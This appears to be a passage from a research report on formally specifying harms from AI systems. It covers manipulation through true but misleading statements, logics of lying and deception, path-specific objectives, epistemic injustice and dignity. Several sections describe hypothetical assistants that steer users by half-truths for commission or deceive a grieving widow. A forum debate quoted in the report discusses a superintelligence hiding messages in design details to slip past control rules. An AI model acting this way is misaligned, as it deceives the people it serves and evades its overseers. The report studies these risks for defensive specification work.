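A specification could avoid these disputes by limiting the amount of influence, which researchers can measure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI system, and then rate it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

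Suppose a specification limited the average shift to 10 points. Every human persuader in the first two studies would pass, since the highest individual estimate was 9.9, and the AI systems would fail. But an AI system restricted to about 51 words per message, at roughly the speed of a human typist, would pass, because its effect fell by 4.2 points, to about the level of debaters who had practised against the AI. Making a system slower and briefer doesn't change whether it misleads people. The limit would also prohibit long, accurate answers that corrected a common mistake if they moved people by more than 10 points, while allowing a half-truth that moved people by five.

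Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of humans. These percentages would be the same whether people had learned something relevant, which we would welcome, or had been tricked, which we would object to. The experiments convincingly measured who persuades more, but a specification against manipulation needs to distinguish these two cases, which the experiments didn't do.

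### The same true sentence

Manipulation doesn't require a false statement. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent plane crashes. This example can be used to test formal languages.

Carla is choosing between a flight and a train, and she asks a travel assistant about the airline. It truthfully answers that the airline had a fatal crash last month. She wrongly concludes that her flight is dangerous and takes the train. Two kinds of assistant could have given this answer. The *informing* assistant reports recent accidents to anyone who asks about an airline. The *steering* assistant earns a commission on train tickets and chose this answer because it predicted that Carla would misread it.

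If the world model records what the assistant said, what Carla believed and which ticket she bought, the two conversations produce the same trace, so no temporal formula can be true of one and false of the other. But a specification applies to a whole policy, and the two policies may differ in other conversations. For example, the steering assistant may leave out the crash when a customer knows how rare crashes are. The rule "report recent accidents to everyone who asks", which can be written in plain LTL, then separates the two assistants. If the informing assistant also leaves out some facts at random to keep its answers short, the rule no longer separates them, and the designer needs to compare traces, as with the companion system that targeted grief.

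If neither assistant can tell its customers apart and most customers misread the sentence, both assistants report the crash to everybody. They then have the same policy $\pi$, so a specification $\psi(\pi, m)$ gives them the same score in every world model $m$. This limit comes from the form of the specification, which has no input for why the system has that policy, and not from temporal logic or any other language.

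What remains different is how the two would have turned out in another world. Let $T_{\text{inf}}$ and $T_{\text{steer}}$ be the training procedures, each of which produces a policy for a given world, and let $m'$ be a world like $m$ except that customers read the sentence correctly. Then

$$T_{\text{inf}}(m') = T_{\text{inf}}(m), \qquad T_{\text{steer}}(m') \ne T_{\text{steer}}(m)$$

because in $m'$ the crash no longer sells train tickets and the steering assistant would have learned to say something else. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar idea by Kenton and colleagues, for whom an agent is, roughly, anything that would have behaved differently had its behaviour had different effects.

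If the two assistants never change, it seems fair to judge them the same, since they behave identically and Carla is equally misled either way. But companies retrain their systems. If customers learn how rare crashes are, the informing assistant will go on reporting accidents, while the steering assistant will look for another sentence that works. A guarantee can cover this difference if it is about the training procedure instead of the finished policy.

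### Stating each axis in each language

When the policies do differ, or when the model includes the assistant's internal workings, a designer can try to write each axis down.

| Axis | Temporal logic | Probabilistic program | Physical world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Needs a predicate for it, defined outside the logic | Statable, if the program includes the training reward and the user's beliefs | Contains the training hardware, but doesn't identify any quantity as the reward |
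| Intent | Needs an operator or predicate for it | Statable, if the program models the assistant's choice as planning | Contains the assistant's circuits, without a definition of a plan |
| Covertness | Partly statable by comparing traces that look the same to the user | Statable, with a variable for what the user is aware of | Contains the user's brain, without a definition of awareness |
| Harm | Needs a predicate for it | Statable, given a default and a utility function | Bodily harm is fairly easy, other kinds need a definition |

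The usual tool for analysing incentives is a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with nodes for the system's decisions, for variables in its environment and for the utility it learns to maximise. If a path leads from a decision to the utility through Carla's belief, the system has an incentive to control that belief. A probabilistic program can be used to calculate the size of the incentive. Suppose the probability that Carla believes the flight is dangerous is 0.8 if she hears about the crash and 0.1 if she doesn't. She takes the train if and only if she believes this, and a train ticket earns £10 in commission. The sentence about the crash then raises the expected commission from £1 to £8, and all of the £7 increase comes through her belief.

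This separates an assistant on commission from one without it, but it can't separate an honest assistant on commission from a steering one, because both have the same £7 incentive and only the steering one acts on it. The diagram may also be hard to draw. It needs separate nodes for a person's beliefs and her preferences, and Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI system may represent the world in quite different terms. Its planning might then influence people without looking like planning to influence anyone.

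Intent also has formal definitions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's says, roughly, that a system intends an action if it performs the action, had an alternative, and could not have expected more utility from any other. By this definition, both assistants may intend the act of saying the sentence. Ashton's definition applies to results. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. The steering assistant meets these conditions for Carla's misreading. The informing assistant may foresee the misreading but gains nothing from it, so it doesn't intend it. Both definitions depend on the system's own utility function and world model. For a language model, these are at best implicit in the network, and the verifier's world model doesn't include them.

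For covertness, a designer can use the fact that HyperLTL can express some kinds of knowledge. Let $v$ stand for everything Carla can observe and $s$ for "the assistant chose its words because she would misread them". A rule that she must be able to tell is

$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\ \mathbf{G}(v_{\pi} \leftrightarrow v_{\pi'}) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}(s_{\pi} \leftrightarrow s_{\pi'})$$

The formula requires that if two conversations look the same to Carla, the assistant steers in both or in neither. Both quantifiers are "for every", so a proof about a sound abstraction carries over to the real system. But an assistant that steers in *every* conversation also satisfies the formula, because the system has no conversation without steering that could look the same to her. The formula in effect assumes that she knows everything the system could do. A modeller can repair this by adding conversations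 that Carla thinks are possible but the system can't produce, such as those with an honest assistant, though the rule then depends on a model of what she thinks is possible.

People could be unaware of a system's decision procedure, its training, or the fact that it is operating at all. Carroll and colleagues see none of these as the one that matters in every context. Awareness is also hard to measure. Asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes, and for some systems even the designers couldn't say whether that answer is correct.

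Harm doesn't distinguish the two assistants, since Carla suffers the same misreading and takes the same train with either one. In other cases it could distinguish harmful influence from harmless influence, if the modeller can say how the person would have developed without the system. The person's initial state can't serve as the baseline, because people change anyway and a news service is supposed to update their beliefs. The natural alternative is to estimate how the person's views would have shifted without the recommender, but that could mean with a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product or no platform at all. It also isn't obvious that this should be the standard if the person's views would have become more extreme without the recommender.

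Because of these difficulties, some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation. This definition would be simple, but it would also cover a system that chooses maths exercises for a student who has asked to get better at maths.

### Logics of lying and of influence

Modal logics of communication build beliefs and intentions into the language. Write $B_a\varphi$ for "$a$ believes $\varphi$", $I_a\varphi$ for "$a$ intends that $\varphi$ be true" and $U_{ab}\varphi$ for "$a$ says $\varphi$ to $b$". Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (2015), use operators for belief, intention and communication to distinguish lies from other kinds of dishonesty, including half-truths. A lie that aims to deceive can be written as

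$$U_{ab}\varphi \wedge B_a\neg\varphi \wedge I_aB_b\varphi$$

The speaker says something she believes false and intends the hearer to believe it. The steering assistant doesn't lie in this sense. Its sentence is a half-truth, in which the speaker says a true $\sigma$ so that the hearer will infer a false $\varphi$:

$$U_{ab}\sigma \wedge B_a\sigma \wedge B_a\neg\varphi \wedge B_aB_b(\sigma \rightarrow \varphi) \wedge I_aB_b\varphi$$

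Here $\sigma$ is "the airline had a crash last month" and $\varphi$ is "this flight is dangerous". The steering assistant satisfies all five parts. The informing assistant may satisfy the first four, but it lacks the intention. The logic therefore classifies both assistants correctly once somebody has established what each one believes and intends.

Standard logics of belief fail to capture manipulation that exploits poor reasoning. In their semantics, a person believes whatever is true in every world she considers possible, so she also believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. Suppose Carla knows that an airline had one crash in two million flights and that a risk below one in a million is safe enough. According to the logic, she already believes that the flight is safe enough. Hearing about the crash tells her nothing new, so it cannot change her mind. A real person may well forget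 the arithmetic when she pictures the crash, and a manipulator can rely on that.

Another family of logics, called STIT logics, describes action with an operator meaning "the agent sees to it that". These logics add the choices open to each agent to a model of branching time. In *A STIT Logic for Reasoning About Social Influence* (2016), Lorini and Sartor add operators for how one agent's choices affect another's rational choices. Roughly, $a$ influences $b$ to bring about $\varphi$ if $a$'s choice ensures that $b$, choosing rationally, will make $\varphi$ true. An employer who doubles the pay for night shifts influences a worker in this way. The definition classifies such cases correctly and distinguishes influence from force, because the worker still makes a choice.

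The long video series is a counterexample to this definition. A user who watches the seventh hour because she has already watched six isn't choosing rationally, so the recommender doesn't influence her in the defined sense, though critics accuse it of influencing users this way. The definition also applies equally to a blackmailer's threat and a friend's generous offer, so a designer would have to add a criterion for which influence is wrong.

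### Deception in causal games

A structural causal game is a causal model with several decision-makers, each with a utility of its own. Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues use such games in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) to define deception without looking inside anyone's mind. In their definition, $S$ deceives $T$ about $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

- $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision.
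- $T$ believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false.
- $S$ does not believe $\varphi$.

Here, an agent believes $\varphi$ if it acts as it would after observing that $\varphi$ is true, and would act differently after observing that $\varphi$ is false. For example, Carla believes the flight is dangerous if she takes the train, would still take it if she knew the flight was dangerous, and would fly if she knew it was safe.

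The test for intention is whether the outcome was the reason for the action. Roughly, $S$ intended the outcome if some alternative action would have served $S$ just as well had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. If Carla were certain to take the train, the steering assistant would earn its £10 whether or not it mentioned the crash, so it intended her decision. Suppose the informing assistant gets one point for answering her question and none for staying silent. It would do better by answering even if she were certain to take the train, so it didn't intend her decision. The definition therefore distinguishes the two assistants using counterfactual queries, which the guaranteed-safe design allows.

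Because the definition makes belief depend on action, it misses deceptions that don't change what the victim does. Suppose a companion system falsely tells a widow that her husband had spoken of her on the day he died. If she would behave the same way whether or not this was true, she has no belief about it in the model, so the definition does not count it as deception. Many people would say the system had deceived her about something very important. The modeller could add an action that depends on the belief, such as what she would say if someone asked her, but would have to anticipate the need for it.

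### Removing the incentive

A designer could instead aim for a system with no incentive to change people's beliefs. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designer marks part of the state as *delicate*, which Carroll and colleagues describe as the parts of the human that the system should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs or moods. The system then learns to maximise only the effects of its actions that don't run through the delicate state.

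If $R$ is the reward, $B_a$ the belief that Carla would have after action $a$, and $\bar a$ a default action, the ordinary objective and the path-specific one are

$$\mathbb{E}[R(a, B_a)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[R(a, B_{\bar a})]$$

The second expression scores the action $a$ as if Carla's belief had stayed what it would have been under the default. It is a counterfactual query because it combines two different actions in one course of events. If the default is silence about the crash, the ordinary objective gives £8 for mentioning the crash and £1 for silence. The path-specific objective gives £1 for both, so the assistant gains nothing by frightening her.

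This also meets the condition on training from the case of the identical policies. In the world where customers read the sentence correctly, $B_{\bar a}$ is unchanged, so the objective is unchanged and favours the same policy (if the training breaks ties in the same way). The method therefore addresses a difference that no specification of the finished policy could express.

However, removing the incentive doesn't remove the effect. Suppose the sentence about the crash comes with a link to a news site that pays the assistant 50p. Mentioning the crash now has a path-specific value of £1.50, compared with £1 for silence, so the assistant mentions it and frightens as many customers as the steering assistant did. It doesn't intend to frighten them, which may matter morally, but Carla still misses her flight. The method works best when the delicate state is unlikely to change much unless something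 deliberately influences it.

Marking beliefs as delicate is also unsuitable for systems whose job is to change beliefs. If a student's understanding is marked as delicate, a maths tutoring system gets no credit for anything the student learns. A designer could mark only some beliefs as delicate, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a clear way to decide which aspects of a person a system may influence.

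### The proposal to bar mental influence

In May 2024, Joar Skalse announced Dalrymple and colleagues' paper on guaranteed-safe AI in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. A debate about mental influence followed. Joe Collman wrote, in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, that he had seen no plausible case for a specification that was both sufficient and achievable. He thought a rule about boundaries seemed achievable but would not help to allow desirable mental influences while excluding undesirable ones. The thread also includes the more pointed question of what kind of specification would let someone radically change her ideas but not be driven insane.

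A limit on the size of the change doesn't help, because both changes are large. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking users in advance how they would like to be influenced, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of the change. But someone who has gone mad may approve of the change afterwards, and someone argued out of a cherished belief might have refused in advance. A specification could require approval both before and after, but this would rule out many conversions that people are later grateful for.

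Dalrymple proposed avoiding the question for now. Writing as davidad in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he suggested that until somebody solves "ambitious value alignment", very capable systems should influence people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance. He had in mind tasks such as installing solar panels with robots that talk to people only from a highly structured script. The rule would permit any influence the installed panels might have on how a town thinks about energy.

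In a causal model, the rule is roughly that once we know how far the agreed goals have been achieved, nothing else about the system's actions should affect what people think. We can state this if the model has variables for the goals and for people's minds. But a goal leaves many details open. For example, the goal that every house in a town has panels by December doesn't specify where the robots should start. If they start in the streets that support the mayor, they may affect an election.

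Collman objected that the rule only forces a malicious superintelligence to manipulate people indirectly, and he wanted a stronger assurance from anything called guaranteed safe. Dalrymple had himself noted that a system might hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of its engineering designs, but he expected training to reduce this risk to an acceptable level by penalising complicated designs and any bias in choosing among equally complicated ones. Collman was not convinced, because a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out, and because he expected such penalties to remove helpful behaviour too.

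In another comment, davidad described a stricter remedy, which is to require a provably unique solution or convert every solution to a standard form, for instance by sorting. If the robots must visit the streets in alphabetical order, the order may still affect the election, but the system can't choose it for that effect. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, replied that eliminating all such freedom would probably take too much computation. If about one bit of freedom per sentence remains, a thousand sentences can carry a thousand bits, which is enough for a short message.

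These remedies limit how much a system can communicate through its choices, and for solar panels that may be good enough. But they don't resolve a question from Wei Dai, who writes on the same forum. He asked how a specification can forbid propaganda while allowing the butterfly effects on people that follow from anything a system does to achieve its goals. Dalrymple thought that very capable general-purpose chatbots would need value alignment first, and he did not offer the rule as a way to make conversation safe. For a tutor or a medical adviser, the agreed goal is itself a change in what somebody believes, so the rule permits whatever influence passes through that goal. If the goal is "the patient understands her treatment", someone still has to define "understands".

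## Harms to people as knowers

In 2013 the city council of Flint, Michigan, decided to take the city's water from the polluted Flint River. Residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage. The authorities repeatedly dismissed the complaints, until academic researchers found alarmingly high levels of lead. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, use the case to introduce a kind of harm separate from the poisoning, which is that the authorities didn't believe residents who knew their water was bad and said so.

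An *epistemic harm* is damage to someone's ability to know things, to be believed or to make sense of her own experience. It needs no manipulator. Suppose a city like Flint answers questions about tap water through an AI assistant, and Dana lives in a district with lead pipes. The assistant could harm her in several ways:

- *False belief*: it wrongly tells her that the water is safe, and she believes it.
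- *Ignorance*: it never mentions the test results, and she has no idea what they are.
- *Lost skill*: after years of asking the assistant, she can no longer read a test report herself.
- *Undeserved disbelief*: she reports brown water, and it gives her report little weight because of who she is.
- *Missing concepts*: she has no words for what is happening to her, and neither does anyone she could tell.

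The last two come from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who coined the term "epistemic injustice". *Testimonial injustice* occurs when people discredit a speaker because of prejudice against her identity. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when others misunderstand someone's experience, or fail to recognise it, because no shared concept fits it. Kay and colleagues give the example of transgender people in societies with little understanding of gender variance, where the misunderstanding can deprive them of healthcare, jobs and housing.

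### Knowledge as a comparison of traces

In logic, an agent knows $p$ if $p$ is true in every trace that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, write $K_a\varphi$ for "$a$ knows $\varphi$". This formula is true at moment $i$ of a trace $\pi$ if $\varphi$ is true at moment $i$ of every trace $\pi'$ in which $a$ has observed the same things up to then.

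Let $w$ mean "the water is contaminated" and $n$ mean "the assistant shows Dana a warning", and consider a single day. A reliable system has two possible traces, $(w,n)$ and $(\neg w,\neg n)$. A patchy system has those two and a third, $(w,\neg n)$, because it sometimes misses contamination.

On a day with clean water and no warning, Dana knows under the reliable system that the water is clean, because no other trace lacks a warning. Under the patchy system she doesn't know it, because a missed contamination would look the same to her. Yet the day is the same trace, $(\neg w,\neg n)$, under both systems. Whether she knows depends on what else could have happened, so no property of single traces can express it. Knowledge is a hyperproperty, and HyperLTL can state a requirement that Dana always know whether her water is contaminated:

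$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\ (w_\pi \leftrightarrow w_{\pi'})\ \mathbf{W}\ \neg(n_\pi \leftrightarrow n_{\pi'})$$

Any two traces must agree on whether there is contamination for as long as they look the same to her. The reliable system meets this requirement, but the patchy one doesn't. When the traces cover several days, a system that posts its warnings late also fails, because a contaminated week looks the same to her as a clean one until the warning arrives.

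A proof of this rule for a sound abstraction carries over to the real system. A privacy rule requires that somebody does *not* know something, and a proof of that doesn't carry over, for the same reason that a proof that offers are independent of grief doesn't.

HyperLTL can also express knowledge about knowledge. Beutner and Finkbeiner use four quantified traces to say that one agent knows that another doesn't know whether something is true. But HyperLTL and LTL with the operator $K$ added can each express properties that the other cannot. According to Finkbeiner, HyperLTL extended with quantifiers over propositions can express everything that either of them can.

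The definition can't express false belief. The actual trace is always among those that Dana can't rule out, so she can only know what is true. If the water is contaminated, the definition treats a resident who is sure it is clean the same as one who has no opinion, because neither knows it is contaminated. To distinguish them, a modeller needs a variable or an operator for belief, like those that probabilistic programs and logics of lying already use.

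### Common knowledge

Suppose Dana and her neighbour Eli will each complain to the council only if sure that the other will too. Besides knowing about the contamination, each must know that the other knows, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Logicians call this *common knowledge*.

If the water is clean, nobody writes. If it is contaminated, Dana finds out and texts Eli, and each of them replies to every message that arrives. Any message may get lost, which ends the exchange. Suppose Dana's text arrives but Eli's reply gets lost. Both now know that the water is contaminated. But for all Dana knows, her own text got lost, and in that case, for all Eli would know, the water is clean. These two steps lead from the actual trace to one with clean water. Each further message that arrives adds a step to this chain, but the chain still ends in a trace with clean water, so the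 contamination never becomes common knowledge.

In HyperLTL, each step of such a chain takes another quantified trace, and a formula has only a fixed number of them. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Hyperproperties*, therefore add quantifiers over *sets* of traces. With $\pi \sim_D \pi'$ for "Dana can't tell $\pi$ from $\pi'$", and $\sim_E$ for Eli, $\varphi$ is common knowledge on the trace $\pi$ if

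$$\exists X.\ \pi \in X \,\wedge\, \big(\forall\pi' \in X.\,\forall\pi''.\ (\pi' \sim_D \pi'' \vee \pi' \sim_E \pi'') \rightarrow \pi'' \in X\big) \,\wedge\, \forall\pi' \in X.\ \varphi(\pi')$$

The set $X$ contains the actual trace and every trace that either of them could confuse with a member of $X$, and $\varphi$ is true in every trace in $X$. In the example, any such set includes the trace with clean water.

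No algorithm can check every formula in the larger logic. Checking common knowledge requires only the smallest suitable set, and Beutner and colleagues built a tool that approximates this set from above and below. The tool can often settle the question, but it is not guaranteed to finish. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024) later gave an algorithm that checks such properties on finite traces as a system runs.

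The distinction between everyone knowing something and its being common knowledge matters for an assistant that talks to each resident alone. A warning read out at a public meeting makes the contamination common knowledge among those present, but the same warning given in ten thousand private chats may inform everybody and leave each person unsure who else has heard. If a specification requires only that every resident know, the city could replace the meeting with the chats and still satisfy it.

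### Knowing why

The most successful formal work on these harms concerns explanations. Finkbeiner and Siber treat explainability as an intended flow of information about what would have happened otherwise. In their model of a hiring system, an applicant applies with a field of work and a gender, a recruiter has a preference for each, and the applicant gets an offer if both match. The explainable version shows the recruiter's preferences after the decision, and the other version hides them. The requirement is

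$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\neg\text{offer} \rightarrow \bigvee_{\alpha,\beta} K_a\big((\alpha \wedge \beta) \mathrel{\Diamond\!\!\rightarrow} \text{offer}\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ range over the applicant's attributes, and the arrow means, roughly, "if this had been so, there might have been an offer".

Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. In the explainable version, she learns that applying for sales would have worked. In the hidden version, the recruiter might equally have wanted an accountant, so she knows that she should have done something differently but not which change would have helped. That knowledge is enough to meet a weaker requirement, which puts $K_a$ in front of the whole list of alternatives.

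The requirement is about explanation, not fairness. An employer who hires only men and openly says so can satisfy the requirement. The model treats gender as something an applicant could have chosen differently, so a rejected woman knows that she would have got the job as a man. Finkbeiner and Siber point out that this explanation gives her nothing to act on, and show how to exclude alternatives that change her gender. Once these are excluded, even the version that shows everything fails the requirement from the applicant's point of view.

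An algorithm can check any formula of this logic on a system with finitely many states, but the computation required can grow extremely fast as operators for knowledge and counterfactuals are nested more deeply.

Explanations can also reveal too much. A rejected applicant who learns she asked for too high a salary may be able to work out what a similar, successful applicant will earn. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) studies this conflict between explanation and privacy in a Dutch auction, where the price falls step by step and the first bidder wins. A losing bidder wants to know how much earlier she should have bid.

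| What a bidder sees | Can she learn why she lost? | Do rival bids stay private? |
|---|---|---|
| Her own bids and the auctioneer | no | yes |
| Everybody's bids | yes | no |
| Her own bids, the auctioneer and a signal when the first bid arrives | yes | yes |

She learns from the signal when somebody bid but not who. The cause of a loss can stretch over any number of moments, so no finite list can cover every possible explanation. The formula instead requires that there be a set of traces $X$ such that she knows $X$ to be the cause. This again quantifies over sets, but Finkbeiner and colleagues restrict the quantifier enough for an algorithm to check the requirements they define. Their prototype handled systems with up to several thousand states. This is an achievement because a verifier can establish that people learn the reason for a decision without learning other people's secrets.

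### Information without understanding

The operator $K$ treats people as knowing everything that follows from what they know, the same defect that kept the logics of belief from describing Carla's poor arithmetic. Suppose an employer satisfies the explainability requirement by publishing the complete code of its hiring program and all its inputs. By this definition, every rejected applicant knows what would have got her the job, because she could in principle compute it, although hardly any applicant could do so in practice.

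The definition also assumes that people know which traces are possible. Under the reliable water system, Dana can infer from silence that the water is clean only if she knows that the system never misses a contamination. Finkbeiner and Siber expressly do not address how to present an explanation or which explanations matter to a particular person. A designer could define understanding by a test, such as whether a patient can say what to do if she misses a dose. A probabilistic program can state a bound on the chance that she passes. But a system that optimises for the test may teach her little beyond the answers.

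Lost skill is out of reach for a different reason. Both explainability papers use a version of $K$ with perfect recall, in which agents remember everything they have observed and can always use it. Someone like that never gets worse at judging. A probabilistic program can describe the loss if it includes a variable for skill. Suppose Dana reads test reports correctly 80% of the time alone and 95% of the time with the assistant's help. Two years later she still scores 95% with help, but only 55% alone. A rule that she must judge correctly at least 90% of the time when using the assistant is satisfied throughout. The designer needs a rule about an intervention:

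$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{assistant switched off}) \ge 0.8$$

where "switched off" is something we do to the program, not evidence we condition on. The rule is easy to write. It takes a judgement outside the language to decide which skills people should keep, since most of them are glad to have lost the skill of long division.

Trust is missing too. If the city's warnings are always true, then Dana "knows" the water is contaminated as soon as she reads one, even if she doesn't believe it. Kay and colleagues note that people whom institutions have long ignored may come to trust those institutions less, even when the institutions offer sound medical advice. A modeller who includes a variable for belief can measure the gap between how often warnings are right and how often residents believe them. But a resident whom the city has lied to for years may have good reason to doubt a true warning.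 Whether the city deserves her trust depends on the evidence she has, so the model must also include the city's past conduct.

### Undeserved disbelief

Part of testimonial injustice is a comparison that HyperLTL can state. Let $r$ stand for everything in a resident's report and $s$ for "the assistant sends an inspector". The rule

$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\ \mathbf{G}(r_\pi \leftrightarrow r_{\pi'}) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}(s_\pi \leftrightarrow s_{\pi'})$$

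requires the same response to the same report, whoever sends it. The difficulty is that facts about the sender can be relevant. A report of brown water from a district with lead pipes may deserve more attention than the same words from elsewhere, and the rule forbids that. A designer might therefore ask for credibility in proportion to accuracy.

Suppose two districts send 1,000 reports each, of which 800 are correct in the east and 400 in the west. The assistant should then take an eastern report twice as seriously as a western one. But the city knows only which reports its officials accepted. If they accepted every correct report from the west but dismissed three quarters of the correct ones from the east, the records show 400 correct western reports and 200 eastern ones. A specification based on those records requires the assistant to take eastern reports half as seriously, and the verifier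 will prove that it does. Flint's records from the years of dismissed complaints may well have looked like this. The language can state the harm here, but the variable called "correct" reflects the officials' prejudice, which the specification was meant to rule out.

Kay and colleagues add that people who unfairly disbelieve a person in these cases also trust the algorithm too much. They cite a prisoner who was denied parole because of a wrong score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. He stayed in prison even after he showed human supervisors evidence of the error. No rule about the program's output alone would cover this harm, so the world model must include the officials and how much they defer to the score.

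A generative model can also spread disbelief that already exists. In a 2023 test by the company NewsGuard, ChatGPT repeated false narratives in response to 80 of 100 prompts. One response claimed that bereaved parents who spoke out after the Parkland school shooting were paid actors. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the test simulated misinformation and did not record harm to anyone. A specification can easily forbid that particular claim, but it is harder to model how such claims affect the parents' credibility with everyone who hears them.

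Comparing runs works better for unequal access to information. Kay and colleagues describe a study by Kazenwadel and Steinert in which GPT-3.5 gave lower average death tolls for the same airstrike on alleged Kurdish fighters when asked in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish. A designer can require that two runs given the same question in different languages produce the same figure. For death tolls, it is clear enough what "the same question" means. But *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) traces hermeneutical injustice to languages whose training data lack the words for a community's own concepts. A question that depends on such a concept has no counterpart in the other language, so there is no second run to compare.

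### A concept missing from the list

The formal languages in this report all start from a list of predicates. Beutner and Finkbeiner, for example, assume a fixed set before they define anything else. This suggests an argument that hermeneutical injustice is beyond them:

1. A specification can mention only what the predicates on its list describe.
2. To say that a needed concept is missing from the list, a sentence would have to mention either the concept or the list.
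3. The concept isn't on the list, and the predicates describe the world and not the list.
4. So no specification can say that a needed concept is missing from its own list.

A standard example of a missing concept is sexual harassment, which many women experienced before the term came into use in the 1970s. An office of that period might have had a complaint form with the options "assault", "pay dispute", "personality clash" and "none of these". A designer today can model the office with a predicate $h$, "a manager sexually harasses an employee", and a predicate $f$, "the form has a category for it". The rule $\mathbf{G}(h \rightarrow f)$ then requires the form to have a category for sexual harassment whenever it occurs. The argument doesn't apply here because the specification includes the concept that the form lacks.

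A specification can also address gaps in an AI system's concepts once somebody has noticed them. Kay and colleagues discuss images generated by Midjourney in which a time traveller takes selfies with Native Americans and Japanese warriors, all smiling like modern Americans. They call this *generative hermeneutical ignorance*. After a blogger had pointed out the smiles, a designer could write a rule about facial expressions, though few would have thought of it before.

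The argument does hold when the specification's designer shares the gap, working in the same period with only the form's categories. In one office, a manager keeps making advances to a typist, and her complaint is recorded as a personality clash. In another, two typists dislike each other. If the model gives both offices the same traces, the specification has an expressive limit relative to those categories. A new predicate would remove the limit, but nobody in charge draws the distinction it would express. Kay and colleagues warn that the people who build and oversee AI systems are less likely to notice such gaps because of their position. *Equity Bias* (2026) likewise argues that epistemic injustice in AI reflects deep social inequalities, so better data and models won't be enough.

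Some logics can quantify over predicates that nobody listed, or over sets of traces, but neither kind of quantifier can separate the two offices, because the offices have the same traces. Beutner and colleagues give a formula that begins "there is a proposition $q$", in which $q$ marks a deadline, at an unspecified time, that all traces must meet. This $q$ is only a pattern of true and false over time. The sets $X$ in the auction example consist of traces built from the listed predicates.

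A language could instead refer to its own vocabulary, with a predicate for "the list can express this concept". If we treat a concept as a way of grouping incidents, ten kinds of incident give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible concepts. A form with three exclusive categories and a box for "none of these" sorts the incidents into four classes, so it can express at most $2^4 = 16$ of those concepts. The language can now state that some concept is missing, and this is true of the form, which lacks at least 1,008. But it would be true of almost any form, and nearly all the missing concepts are useless, whereas the complaint is that a *needed* one is missing. Such a language technically avoids the argument, but somebody still has to say what makes a concept needed, and the people best placed to do so are those who have had the experience.

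A specification can at least require a response to people whose experience fits none of the system's categories. A rule in plain linear temporal logic (LTL) might say that whenever someone rejects every category, another person eventually records the account in the speaker's own words and reviews the list of categories. The designer can write this rule without knowing which concept is missing. If the review adds a predicate, the verifier has to start again, because the old proof doesn't cover it. The rule also applies only when someone rejects every category. A typist who has no concept for what her manager is doing may tick "personality clash", and others say nothing because they expect nobody to understand, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls *testimonial smothering*. In both cases the system satisfies the rule even if nobody records an account or reviews the list.

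## Dignity

The typist whose office filed her complaint as a personality clash could object to the wrong label, and also to being treated as somebody whose troubles were not worth a proper look. The second objection is about dignity, a word with many meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* lists rank, honour, poise and self-respect among them, and explains that "human dignity" now typically means a basic worth or status that belongs to all persons equally. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity*, the concept sometimes produces strict prohibitions and sometimes empowers individuals, so both sides in a dispute about assisted dying, for example, can appeal to it.

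A designer who wants a system to respect dignity may worry that it will treat some people as counting for less, use people merely as a means, or treat them with contempt. These can easily occur separately. For example, a pickpocket uses his victim merely as a means but may think well of her. A receptionist who sneers at a patient shows contempt for him but isn't using him for anything.

### Equal standing

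Equal standing is awkward to put in a specification because, on the usual view, nobody can lose it. Like the dignity variable that no action could change, it would have the same value whatever a system did. (The philosopher Suzy Killmister takes human dignity to be a status that people confer. On her view it could vary, but a modeller would have to represent who confers the status and how.)

A useful rule has to specify how people are treated. HyperLTL can express the rule that the same request must get the same response, whoever makes it. A care robot that answers some residents' bells promptly and keeps others waiting violates this rule, but a care home can leave the bathroom door open on every resident without violating it.

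### What an act means

The open door seems to wrong the residents because of the attitude it shows. Anderson and Pildes, in *Expressive Theories of Law*, call this an *expressive harm*, which a person suffers when others treat her according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes toward her. In their example, neighbours toss beer bottles onto your lawn. You have to clear up the mess, and the neighbours have also shown that they don't care about your interests. If the wind had blown the same bottles there from their bin, you would have the same mess but would not have suffered an expressive harm.

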